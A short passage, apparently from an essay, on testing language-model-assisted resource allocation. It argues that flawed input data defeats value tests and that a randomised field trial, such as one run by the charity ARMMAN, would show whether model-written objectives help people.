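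Staff were supposed to check the list before cancelling anything. Even a model with perfect values would have given bad advice from those figures, and none of the kidney or fairness tests would have revealed the problem.

Testing a model on old files whose facts people have already checked would catch many such errors. To find out whether the model's choices leave people better off, an allocator would need something like ARMMAN's field trial. The charity could randomly assign women to its existing objective or to one written by a language model, then compare the two arms on the health of the group it had asked the model to favour.
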